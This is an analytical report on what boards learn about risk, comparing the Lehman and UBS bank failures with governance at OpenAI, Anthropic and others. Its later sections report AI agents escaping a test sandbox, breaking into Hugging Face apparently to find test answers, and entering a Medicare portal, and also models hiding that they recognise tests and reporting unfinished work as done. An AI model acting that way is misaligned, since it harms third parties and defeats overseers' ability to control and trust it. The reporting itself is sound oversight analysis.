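In a simplified example of the trade-off, with invented numbers, keeping control of a decision is worth 10 to the chief executive, and informed advice adds 3 if he keeps control.

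| Board | Chance of losing control if silent | Chance if he tells the board | Expected value of silence | Expected value of telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5% | 15% | 9.5 | 11.05 |
| Strict | 10% | 50% | 9 | 6.5 |

The chief executive confides in the friendly board because its advice is worth more to him than the small extra risk that it will take over, but he tells the strict board nothing. With these figures, if a board had a 10% chance of taking over even without his information, he would speak only if doing so kept that chance below about 31%. Directors cannot solve the problem by promising to be lenient, because once they have the information they will want to use it. Shareholders can make that leniency credible by electing a friendlier board, and the model's main result is that this is sometimes their best choice.

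Adams and Ferreira argue that a board cannot simply punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need and cannot tell a chief executive who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Lehman's directors, for example, had never heard of the bank's limit on single deals, so they could not have punished management for failing to report breaches of it.

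The rest of the Lehman record fits the model poorly. Lehman's board was friendly by most standards, since Fuld chaired it and every director supported the growth strategy, so the executives should have had little to fear from telling it more. They may have held back because they did not think the board's advice was worth having. Lana Franks Harber, preparing the mortgage presentation of March 2007, wrote that the board was not sophisticated about subprime. Management is candid with a friendly board only if it also respects the board's judgement. If informed advice is worth nothing in the table above, the chief executive gets 8.5 from telling even the friendly board and 9.5 from silence, so he keeps quiet whoever the directors are.

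In the model, it can also be rational for an executive to engage in the conduct that the Delaware court in the AIG case called a fraud on the board. The model does not estimate how common such conduct is, and it does not apply to UBS, where the executives had no accurate information to withhold.

It does suggest how to toughen a board without losing information. The chief executive's temptation to stay silent matters only when no one else has the facts, so giving the chief risk officer direct access to the directors, as Walker proposed, weakens it. Another solution is to have one board advise and another monitor, as in countries with two-tier boards. Adams and Ferreira found that this removes the trade-off between toughness and information. Walker saw no sign that supervisory directors in those countries were better informed, though he was comparing impressions rather than data.

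### Firms that saw the danger earlier

Each bank inquiry examined one firm, but the Senior Supervisors Group compared eleven that had very different results in the early months of the crisis. Its members sent all eleven the same questionnaire, met the firms' senior managers in November 2007, and tested their conclusions in February 2008 on a larger group that included five more firms.

Some of the eleven had recognised the risks and cut them, some had recognised and accepted them, and others had failed to see them in time. The second group corresponds fairly well to boards that agreed, and the third to banks that had not put the facts together, although the regulators were mainly describing executives.

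How early concerns reached senior managers made a large difference. Senior managers at nearly every firm were discussing the changes in the market by the first half of 2007, but at some firms the concerns had reached them by the summer of 2006, which gave those firms up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still cheap. At others, the Senior Supervisors Group found that layers of hierarchy had acted as "filters", delaying or distorting the information sent to senior managers. Some of the better firms removed layers as events unfolded, so that senior managers could hear from people closer to the trades.

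Information also had to pass between a firm's businesses. In some firms, managers of one business noticed that lenders were relaxing their standards while managers of another kept buying the resulting loans to package into CDOs. The better firms used default rates from their consumer lending to decide how many mortgage securities to hold. UBS's analysts had been warning investors about subprime loans while its CDO desk was buying, so UBS belongs with the first group.

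The firms that did better looked at the same position in several ways, sometimes including both its gross and its net size. They doubted the rating agencies and estimated the value of complex securities themselves. After the market froze, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out its price. The firms that did worse kept valuing super-senior CDO layers at or near face value as the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

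None of the firms cited a lack of independence among risk staff as a problem, but at the weaker firms these staff lacked contact with the people running the businesses. This complicates the case for reforms that rely on independent risk staff, because a risk department can be independent and still too remote to learn what the traders are doing.

The comparison has limits beyond those the regulators acknowledged at the time. They did not name the firms or say how many fell into each group, so outsiders cannot check the pattern. When they judged which firms had communicated well, they also already knew which had lost money.

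Nineteen months later the regulators published better evidence on boards in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). Twenty large firms had scored themselves in early 2009 against 188 recommendations, grouped into 32 topics. All twenty rated themselves fully in line with the recommendations on governance roles, policies, and internal coordination and communication. Only seven gave themselves that rating for identifying concentrations of risk, and only seven for the range of disasters in their stress tests.

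Several senior managers nevertheless admitted that the risks their firms had taken differed from those their boards thought they were taking. This is the most direct evidence that the problem extended beyond the banks with published inquiries. The regulators rarely saw a firm give its board a sound measure of risk alongside the limit, the capital the firm would need to hold after a loss of that size, and the steps management could take to rebuild capital. Lehman's directors did usually see the limit.

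The perfect scores on governance are doubtful, and the Senior Supervisors Group thought the self-assessments were too positive overall. Some firms had recently made real changes, so a high score for 2009 does not contradict a poor record in 2007. But the regulators called many of these changes "low-hanging fruit", such as new reporting lines and committee charters, and could not yet tell whether they had improved anything. Firms claimed that their directors had the necessary expertise but offered little evidence. Because every firm got full marks, the scores also cannot explain why some firms did better than others.

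### Goldman Sachs in December 2006

Goldman Sachs, one of Lehman's main rivals, is the best-known example of a bank that responded early. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money on ten trading days in a row. The losses were small, but Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, later told The New York Times that by the tenth day he and his colleagues thought they should meet to discuss them. About fifteen people, including risk managers and senior traders, reviewed the firm's positions and models. The traders thought the market would get worse, and the group decided to cut Goldman's exposure. During 2007 the firm went further and bet that the market would fall.

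Viniar compared the profits and losses with what the risk models had led him to expect and asked why they differed, which did not require a forecast of the housing market. This works only if a bank revalues its positions honestly every day. While UBS staff recorded the bank's super-senior positions as safe and hedged, those positions could not have produced a ten-day run of losses, so the same comparison would have shown its finance director nothing unusual.

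Lehman responded more slowly. Nagioff's stress test on takeover loans settled the argument there too, but it came five months after Goldman's meeting, and the firm did not slow its lending until August.

Goldman's story deserves some scepticism, because an executive told it after the event and it reflects well on his own firm. It is also about managers, so it does not establish what Goldman's directors heard or whether they would have intervened if the managers had done nothing. Good information did not make Goldman safe, since the firm took $10 billion of government capital in October 2008. It also did not protect the clients on the other side of Goldman's trades. In 2010 the firm paid $550 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in a CDO built from mortgages.

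### Risk officers and board ratings in the data

Studying many banks is one way around the weaknesses of a single case. The finance researchers Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined whether banks with powerful risk staff had fared better. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), they scored American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, on the strength and independence of their risk staff. One version of the score, in the paper's appendix, combined seven items, including whether the bank had a CRO, whether the CRO was among its five best-paid executives, whether the risk committee had experience, and whether the risk staff reported to the board.

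In an early draft covering the 74 largest listed companies, Ellul and Yerramilli found that those with high scores in 2006 owned fewer mortgage securities without government backing and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The later version, which extended the data to cover 1995 to 2010, found that high scorers had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk the next year. Tail risk is a measure of how badly a bank does on its worst days.

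A cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and avoid subprime mortgages, in which case the officer's standing would reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks. They also allowed for the possibility that past losses lead a bank to strengthen its controls. These methods help, but they cannot remove the effect of a new, more cautious chief executive who changes the risk officer's standing and the bank's lending at the same time.

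The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later made a better test possible. It required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some already had them, and the rest had to comply whether they were cautious or not. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used this to separate the effects of the two requirements from the character of the bank, and found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk.

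Both results may be right. If Congress requires a bank to have a CRO, the other executives may still ignore that officer, and several items in Ellul and Yerramilli's score measure the CRO's standing more than whether the bank has one. Lehman had a risk committee and a CRO, Madelyn Antoncic, who still lost most of her arguments. Another possibility is that risk officers have influence only at banks that were already inclined to be careful. Either way, creating the post is not enough. *Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, is more encouraging because it links boards' adoption of formal risk appetite practices to better performance. But it covers practices that banks adopted after regulators had intervened, when much else was also changing.

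In a 2012 study, the economists Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared the share returns of large banks around the world between July 2007 and December 2008 to see whether those with better-rated boards had lost less. Banks whose boards scored well on conventional measures, such as independence from management, did no better than others and, if anything, did worse. The banks that did better had entered the crisis with less debt relative to their capital and had earned lower returns in 2006.

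This is strong evidence against the idea that banks failed because their boards lacked independent directors. One explanation is that independent boards did what shareholders wanted before the crisis, pursuing growth and taking risks that were paying well. That supports the view that directors knew enough about the risks and accepted them. Another explanation is that executives told independent boards less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model. Board ratings cannot show which explanation is right because they count directors and committees and don't cover what was in the board pack.

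All such studies have a problem that Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach describe in a survey of research on boards. A board's membership both affects the firm's actions and is affected by them. For example, a bank in trouble may recruit independent directors to reassure investors, which would make it look as though their independence had caused the trouble.

### Studying failures, with hindsight

Most of the table comes from inquiries into banks that failed or needed rescue, so a fault that was common at all banks can easily be mistaken for a cause of failure. In a hypothetical group of 100 banks, 10 fail, and 9 of those 10 boards had received their risk reports late. If 81 of the 90 surviving banks' boards also received late reports, lateness was equally common in both groups and does not help explain which banks failed. If only 30 of them did, then 9 of the 39 banks with late reports failed,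 or 23%, compared with 1 of the other 61, or about 2%. An investigator who reads only the failed banks' files cannot tell which of these situations is the real one.

The regulators' comparison of eleven firms suggests that senior managers heard bad news earlier at the firms that survived. The regulators' later report partly weakens that contrast, because many firms, including some that had not needed government support, concluded that their incentives and controls had failed. So weak reporting to boards was probably widespread, and it did most harm at banks that also had a lot of debt and assets they could not sell.

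But the objection concerns what caused the failures, so it does not affect the evidence about who was told a particular fact. For example, Lehman's auditors did not tell its audit committee about Repo 105, and this would be true even if Lehman had survived.

Hindsight is a separate problem, because an investigator starts from the loss and works back to the person who predicted it, while a director in 2007 faced dozens of concerns and did not know which would matter. If a bank's risk staff raise fifty serious concerns in a year and one turns out to be fatal, a board that closed the business concerned each time would have closed forty-nine sound ones. Dimitrios Kritikos's alarm about Aurora's loans, Paul Moore's complaint at HBOS, the UBS risk managers' visit to New York in 2002 and Goldman's ten days of losses all look like stronger warnings now than they could have at the time. Had mortgages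 recovered in 2007, Viniar's meeting would be either forgotten or remembered as an example of a firm panicking over small losses.

The objection is much weaker where the bank had decided in advance what would count as serious. Lehman chose its own limit on total risk, told the SEC it was a hard limit, and measured its risk against it every day. A director at the September 2007 meeting could have asked why the firm was $97 million over that limit without foreseeing the collapse of the housing market.

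## What is known about the information AI developers' boards receive

No public inquiry has examined an AI developer's board papers as Valukas examined Lehman's. The best evidence comes from a lawsuit over OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, sued it in 2024, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable mission for profit. At the trial in May 2026, former directors and executives testified about what the board had known.

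Musk owns a competing AI developer, xAI, and his lawyers wanted to show that executives had hidden important decisions from the board. They had little interest in evidence that the board was well informed. But some witnesses had no obvious tie to Musk, and all of them testified under oath.

### How directors learned of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in a video deposition that the board learned of the release from social media, not from the company's leaders, the Daily Journal reported. She said she was used to the board not being informed. Shivon Zilis, also a director then, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

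Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her account alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with that of Toner, who has no such connection. "The board" must mean directors who did not work at the company, because Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also sat on it and obviously knew.

Toner first told this story on a podcast in May 2024. Altman answered in an interview soon afterwards that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, that the model behind it had already been available for months, and that he had talked to the board a good deal about plans for releasing models. This explains fairly well why nobody thought to notify the directors. It also means that the executives decided the directors did not need to hear about the product because they had misjudged its importance. Executives could filter the board's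 information in this way without intending to deceive it.

### What Altman said about safety reviews

Toner also made a more serious claim on the podcast, that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so they could not tell how well those processes were working. She was not under oath, and no published board paper confirms or refutes her claim.

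The closest sworn evidence comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal body that reviewed models before release. This was incorrect, and when a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). A chief technology officer is one of the people a director would ask whether a model had passed its review, and if Murati had relied on what Altman told her, she would have given a wrong answer in good faith.

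Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, and may have been referring to the same episode. He alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about this allegation, which he said he expected to prove. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was a paid expert giving an opinion on assumed facts, so his answer is not evidence that the episode happened.

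### The dismissal and return of Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, stating publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors had learned much of what they held against him from his colleagues. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote the board a memo in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against one another.

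Sutskever had been worried for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He was a director throughout that year. An executive on the board is supposed to inform the other directors, but he may say little while he works for the person he is worried about.

Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them. When she joined, she was cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's nonprofit structure would resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By 2023, she said, there were growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's directors had any meaningful oversight of the business it controlled.

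The directors' sources did not support them for long. Murati testified that Altman had created chaos and at times deceived her, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return and said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors had less experience with safety than their predecessors.

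Altman disputes the main charge, and testified that he is honest and disagreed with witnesses who had said otherwise. Quartz (2026) reported that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", and that the board had given him almost no reason except that he had been less than forthcoming. The board's public statement explained just as little. Even if the directors had good evidence that Altman had misled them, they did not present it in time to persuade the employees and investors who wanted him back.

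### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

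Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, cited this review in reply to Toner in May 2024, but it does not really answer her complaint about what the directors had been unable to find out. WilmerHale explained why they had dismissed Altman, but a board can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he fails to tell it. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see whether the lawyers compared the board's papers with what staff knew, the comparison that made Valukas's report so useful.

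Musk lost the case. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as her own, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whose account of the boardroom was right.

| Claim about OpenAI in 2022–23 | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media | Toner's deposition, partly supported by Zilis | Sworn; Altman has defended how he handled it |
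| Altman misinformed directors about safety processes | Toner on a podcast | Unsworn and disputed |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Murati's deposition | Sworn; Altman denies being dishonest |
| Sutskever sent the board a memo accusing Altman of lying | Sutskever's testimony | The memo is documented; the accusation is disputed |
| Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Molo's questions to an expert | Allegation by a lawyer |

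### What OpenAI's safety committee can see and stop

OpenAI now has formal arrangements for keeping its board informed about safety, which it lacked in 2022. In May 2024 its board set up a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman left that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Executives brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model before release, and it receives reports on how models behave afterwards. It can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

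In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and the agreements it reached with them made the committee's power firmer. Under these agreements, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that develops and sells the models. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can order safety measures, up to halting a model's release. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.

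All but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on September 9, 2026. The agreement with California required the Foundation to have a second director from outside the company's board within a year, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The site objects that the same people have to protect the charitable mission and seek a higher valuation for the company. That is a fair objection about loyalty, but the overlap may help keep the Foundation's directors informed, since they don't depend on a separate board to tell them what the company is doing.

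A bigger gap is that the committee's clearest powers and regular briefings concern the release of models, but a developer also runs its models internally, often for months, to train and test them. In its description of the committee, OpenAI does not say how serious a problem during such a test must be before staff have to report it to the directors, or how quickly they must do so.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

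Under a safety policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and its safeguards in periodic Risk Reports. These go to its directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. The trustees can eventually replace directors who ignore the reports. But Anthropic's staff write the reports, and the trustees depend on them much as non-executive directors depend on a board pack. The company also publishes versions of the reports, so outside researchers can look for omissions that the trustees might miss.

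Google and Meta disclose less about their directors. The safety frameworks that both published in February 2025 assign review to executives and internal bodies. Google named councils within the company and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, that would approve the response when a model became dangerously capable. Meta left decisions on high-risk models to senior leaders. These documents show who inside the company decides, but not what information reaches the board. The directors also oversee other businesses, so they must divide their time between AI and matters such as advertising, privacy and antitrust.

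### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents caused two security incidents that tested these arrangements. An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards that its commercial products use because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access.

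The agents got online through a flaw in software that connected the sandbox to outside sources of code. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI realised only days later that its own agents were responsible, and the two companies began to discuss it around July 20, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, relaying a Reuters report.

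People at OpenAI saw warning signs before the breach. The company admitted in a technical report published on August 26 that some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by May 26, more than six weeks before the breach, OpenAI's models had reached the internet from their sandbox and an internal team had noticed. Around that time the models also began to find login details for Hugging Face, though OpenAI thought this was unrelated to the later breach. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that after an alert on June 27, the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

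Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that a group of members of Congress wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so the account is third-hand. If it is accurate, the people who normally brief the directors knew about the weakness in advance and had weighed it against a deadline.

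It is much harder to establish what the directors knew. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, issued on July 21 and updated several times since, that it was "regularly briefing" the Safety and Security Committee on new controls and their impact, and that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. If the sentence about briefings dates from July 21, the committee heard of the breach within days of OpenAI discovering its part in it, which would be quick compared with the bank cases.

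OpenAI said those briefings were about the new controls it was imposing, which slowed its research somewhat. It did not say when the first briefing took place, or whether the committee had heard before July that models were escaping from the sandbox. On July 28 it added that it would take its findings to the committee and an internal advisory group after completing its review. The directors' main account of the failure would therefore come from OpenAI itself. They also had other sources, since OpenAI had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to make their own assessment of how the models had behaved.

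The more capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A committee that learned about models mainly when they were ready for release would have had no regular occasion to discuss it.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, while OpenAI's staff were missing the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, another of the company's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

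On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, only a few cases in which models had used exposed login details on other services. It did not yet know about the Medicare incident, which had happened almost six weeks earlier. A director who read the statement would have had an honest but incomplete account.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at OpenAI |
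|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Models under test reach the internet | An internal team |
| June 18 | Agent enters the Medicare portal | Apparently nobody |
| June 27 | Alert during an evaluation | Staff on call |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody had linked it to OpenAI |
| About July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face begin to talk | Security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes its first statement | Executives and, if the wording is original, the safety committee |
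| August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare entry | Level unknown |
| September 10 | OpenAI tells the Australian government | Level unknown |

No public document shows when OpenAI's directors learned about Medicare, or confirms that they knew before the Australian government did. The directors share responsibility for the company's delay in notifying Australia if executives told them in August, but they had no chance to shorten it if they heard in September. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the relevant dates.

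### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to make this kind of decision. But the public accounts attribute the decision to "OpenAI", and the company has not said whether the committee ordered it, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

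If the executives shelved the model themselves, the episode shows that they were willing to accept a delay, but reveals little about the board. If the committee overruled executives who wanted to proceed, it must have received test results clear enough to act on. It is also unclear who decided on OpenAI's pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, which was still in force at the end of October, according to the lawmakers' letter.

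### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to keep the models from entering other people's systems. Each also promised to have an internal team check that these controls work and an outside auditor or evaluator check them independently.

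The signers also promised that each company will have an independent committee of directors "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee must also make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. Directors who now hear about safety only from the chief executive will be entitled to reports from the people who run the controls and from someone outside the company. OpenAI already had a committee, so its main addition is the auditor's report.

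The promise lacks most of the details needed to check whether companies keep it. The signers did not agree on how soon a committee must hear of an incident, which incidents count, or who qualifies as independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to set standards. Under the accord, the team that saw OpenAI's models reach the internet in May could have waited to tell the committee in a quarterly report read in August without the company breaking its promise.

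The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended". OpenAI had deliberately turned off its commercial safeguards during the Hugging Face evaluation, so an auditor could have found that they were as the company intended. The sandbox would have failed the same audit if the auditor had examined it. An auditor would be more useful to directors if it also judged whether the company's intentions were sensible, but the signers did not promise that. They wrote that it might make sense to put these steps into law as the technology develops.

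### The dismissals of October 2026

The accord entitles directors to reports from safety staff, but staff also have to be willing to report bad news. Around the time of the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI had hired to assess the Hugging Face incident.

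CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership, and argued that the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It has denied dismissing them for raising concerns, and they deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. A developer has good reason to keep details of its models' hacking abilities secret. But the messages were set to disappear, so the evidence that would settle the dispute may no longer exist, and a cautious employee could well say less to outsiders in future. It is not publicly known whether the directors reviewed the dismissals.

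On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to continue its pause until it had independent oversight. They pointed out that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, on August 31, had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. The lawmakers sent eleven sets of questions and requested answers by November 13, though they cannot compel the company to respond by letter.

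The same day, Constantin reported, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the Hugging Face breach through its new monitoring systems, which flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. The result is encouraging but easier to achieve in a replay, because the monitors' designers already knew what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the evaluation run after receiving one on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

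## How far the bank cases apply to AI developers

Before an AI developer releases a new model, its staff prepare an account of the model's dangers, which is the developer's nearest equivalent to a bank's risk report. Developers usually publish a version of this account as a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, runs to more than 300 pages and has enough detail to show where the faults in the banks' reports could recur. In several places, Anthropic avoided those faults.

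### Risk before and after safeguards

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which is for general use, has classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as hacking or dangerous biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant classifiers, so Anthropic offers it only to a few trusted partners.

The two versions correspond closely to gross and net exposure. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers routed the work to Opus 4.8. A director who saw only Fable 5's results would conclude that the new model had added almost nothing to the risk of cyberattacks.

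That conclusion depends on the safeguards working, much as UBS's super-senior positions were hedged only against the first few per cent of losses. Anthropic considers its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. It also thinks that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities. One way would be to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without any classifiers, so a theft would remove all of that protection at once.

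Anthropic published its equivalent of the gross figure that UBS's executives never saw. In the card's summary, it states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. A model meets Anthropic's higher threshold in this area if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and placed it "near the border".

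The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise in which six two-person teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams is a tiny sample, and Anthropic could not check whether the designs would work. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from new weapons was low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain. That conclusion depended on keeping the weights safe, which a director who read only the word "low" would not know.

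Boards will probably face this question again, because Anthropic released the next version in the same two forms in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The gross figure also matters most inside a developer, where staff may turn off the safeguards, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### What the tests leave out

Lehman's stress tests left out property because staff had designed them for assets with a daily price. An AI developer's tests can have similar gaps. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that a developer might not test for some abilities. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in the real world. In addition, the people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it.

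Developers' use of models in their own work is the clearest example of a likely use that checks omit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that the checks developers commission from outsiders still largely left out the risks of using models internally before release. Concentrating on release made sense when models mainly answered customers' questions, just as Lehman's omission was harmless while it owned little property. But both of OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 involved agents that the company itself was running.

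Test results can also be out of date, like the averages that Lehman's directors received. Much of Anthropic's biological testing used an earlier version of Mythos 5. According to a footnote in the card, staff had not directly compared this version with the final one but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities. The staff were probably right, but Lehman's directors missed one line on a slide, and a reader could just as easily miss this footnote.

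A model can also recognise that it is being tested. This problem has no real counterpart at a bank, since running a stress test does not change the value of an office building. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. Even a test that covers every likely use may therefore not show how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

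### Thresholds that change

Lehman kept raising its risk limit to suit the risks it wanted to take, and AI developers face a similar temptation. Schuett noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind committed in their safety policies to pause if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. A pause would cost so much that staff have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate or to redefine the threshold.

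Anthropic's June card documents two changes, one of them to a threshold for models that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive systems. Such a model could do lasting damage if it acted against its developer's intentions. Anthropic revised the threshold to match this danger better, and it believes several past models would meet the new definition. This is the reverse of what Lehman did, because the new threshold covers more models. But once every new model meets a threshold, the board can no longer treat crossing it as a warning.

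The other change is closer to the bank cases. It concerns whether AI could automate AI research, which would speed up the development of still more powerful models. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic used to give weight to how its models scored against humans on a set of research tasks. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of these tasks, and the results can no longer definitively rule out a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic still publishes the results but no longer relies on them to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

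Anthropic had good reason to replace these tasks, which stopped being informative once models did well on them. A low score was strong evidence that a model could not automate research, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can. But the evidence that replaced the tasks is harder to check. Anthropic relies heavily on its staff's experience of using the model. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it was not. Anthropic also uses its own unpublished measures of how much AI has sped up its research.

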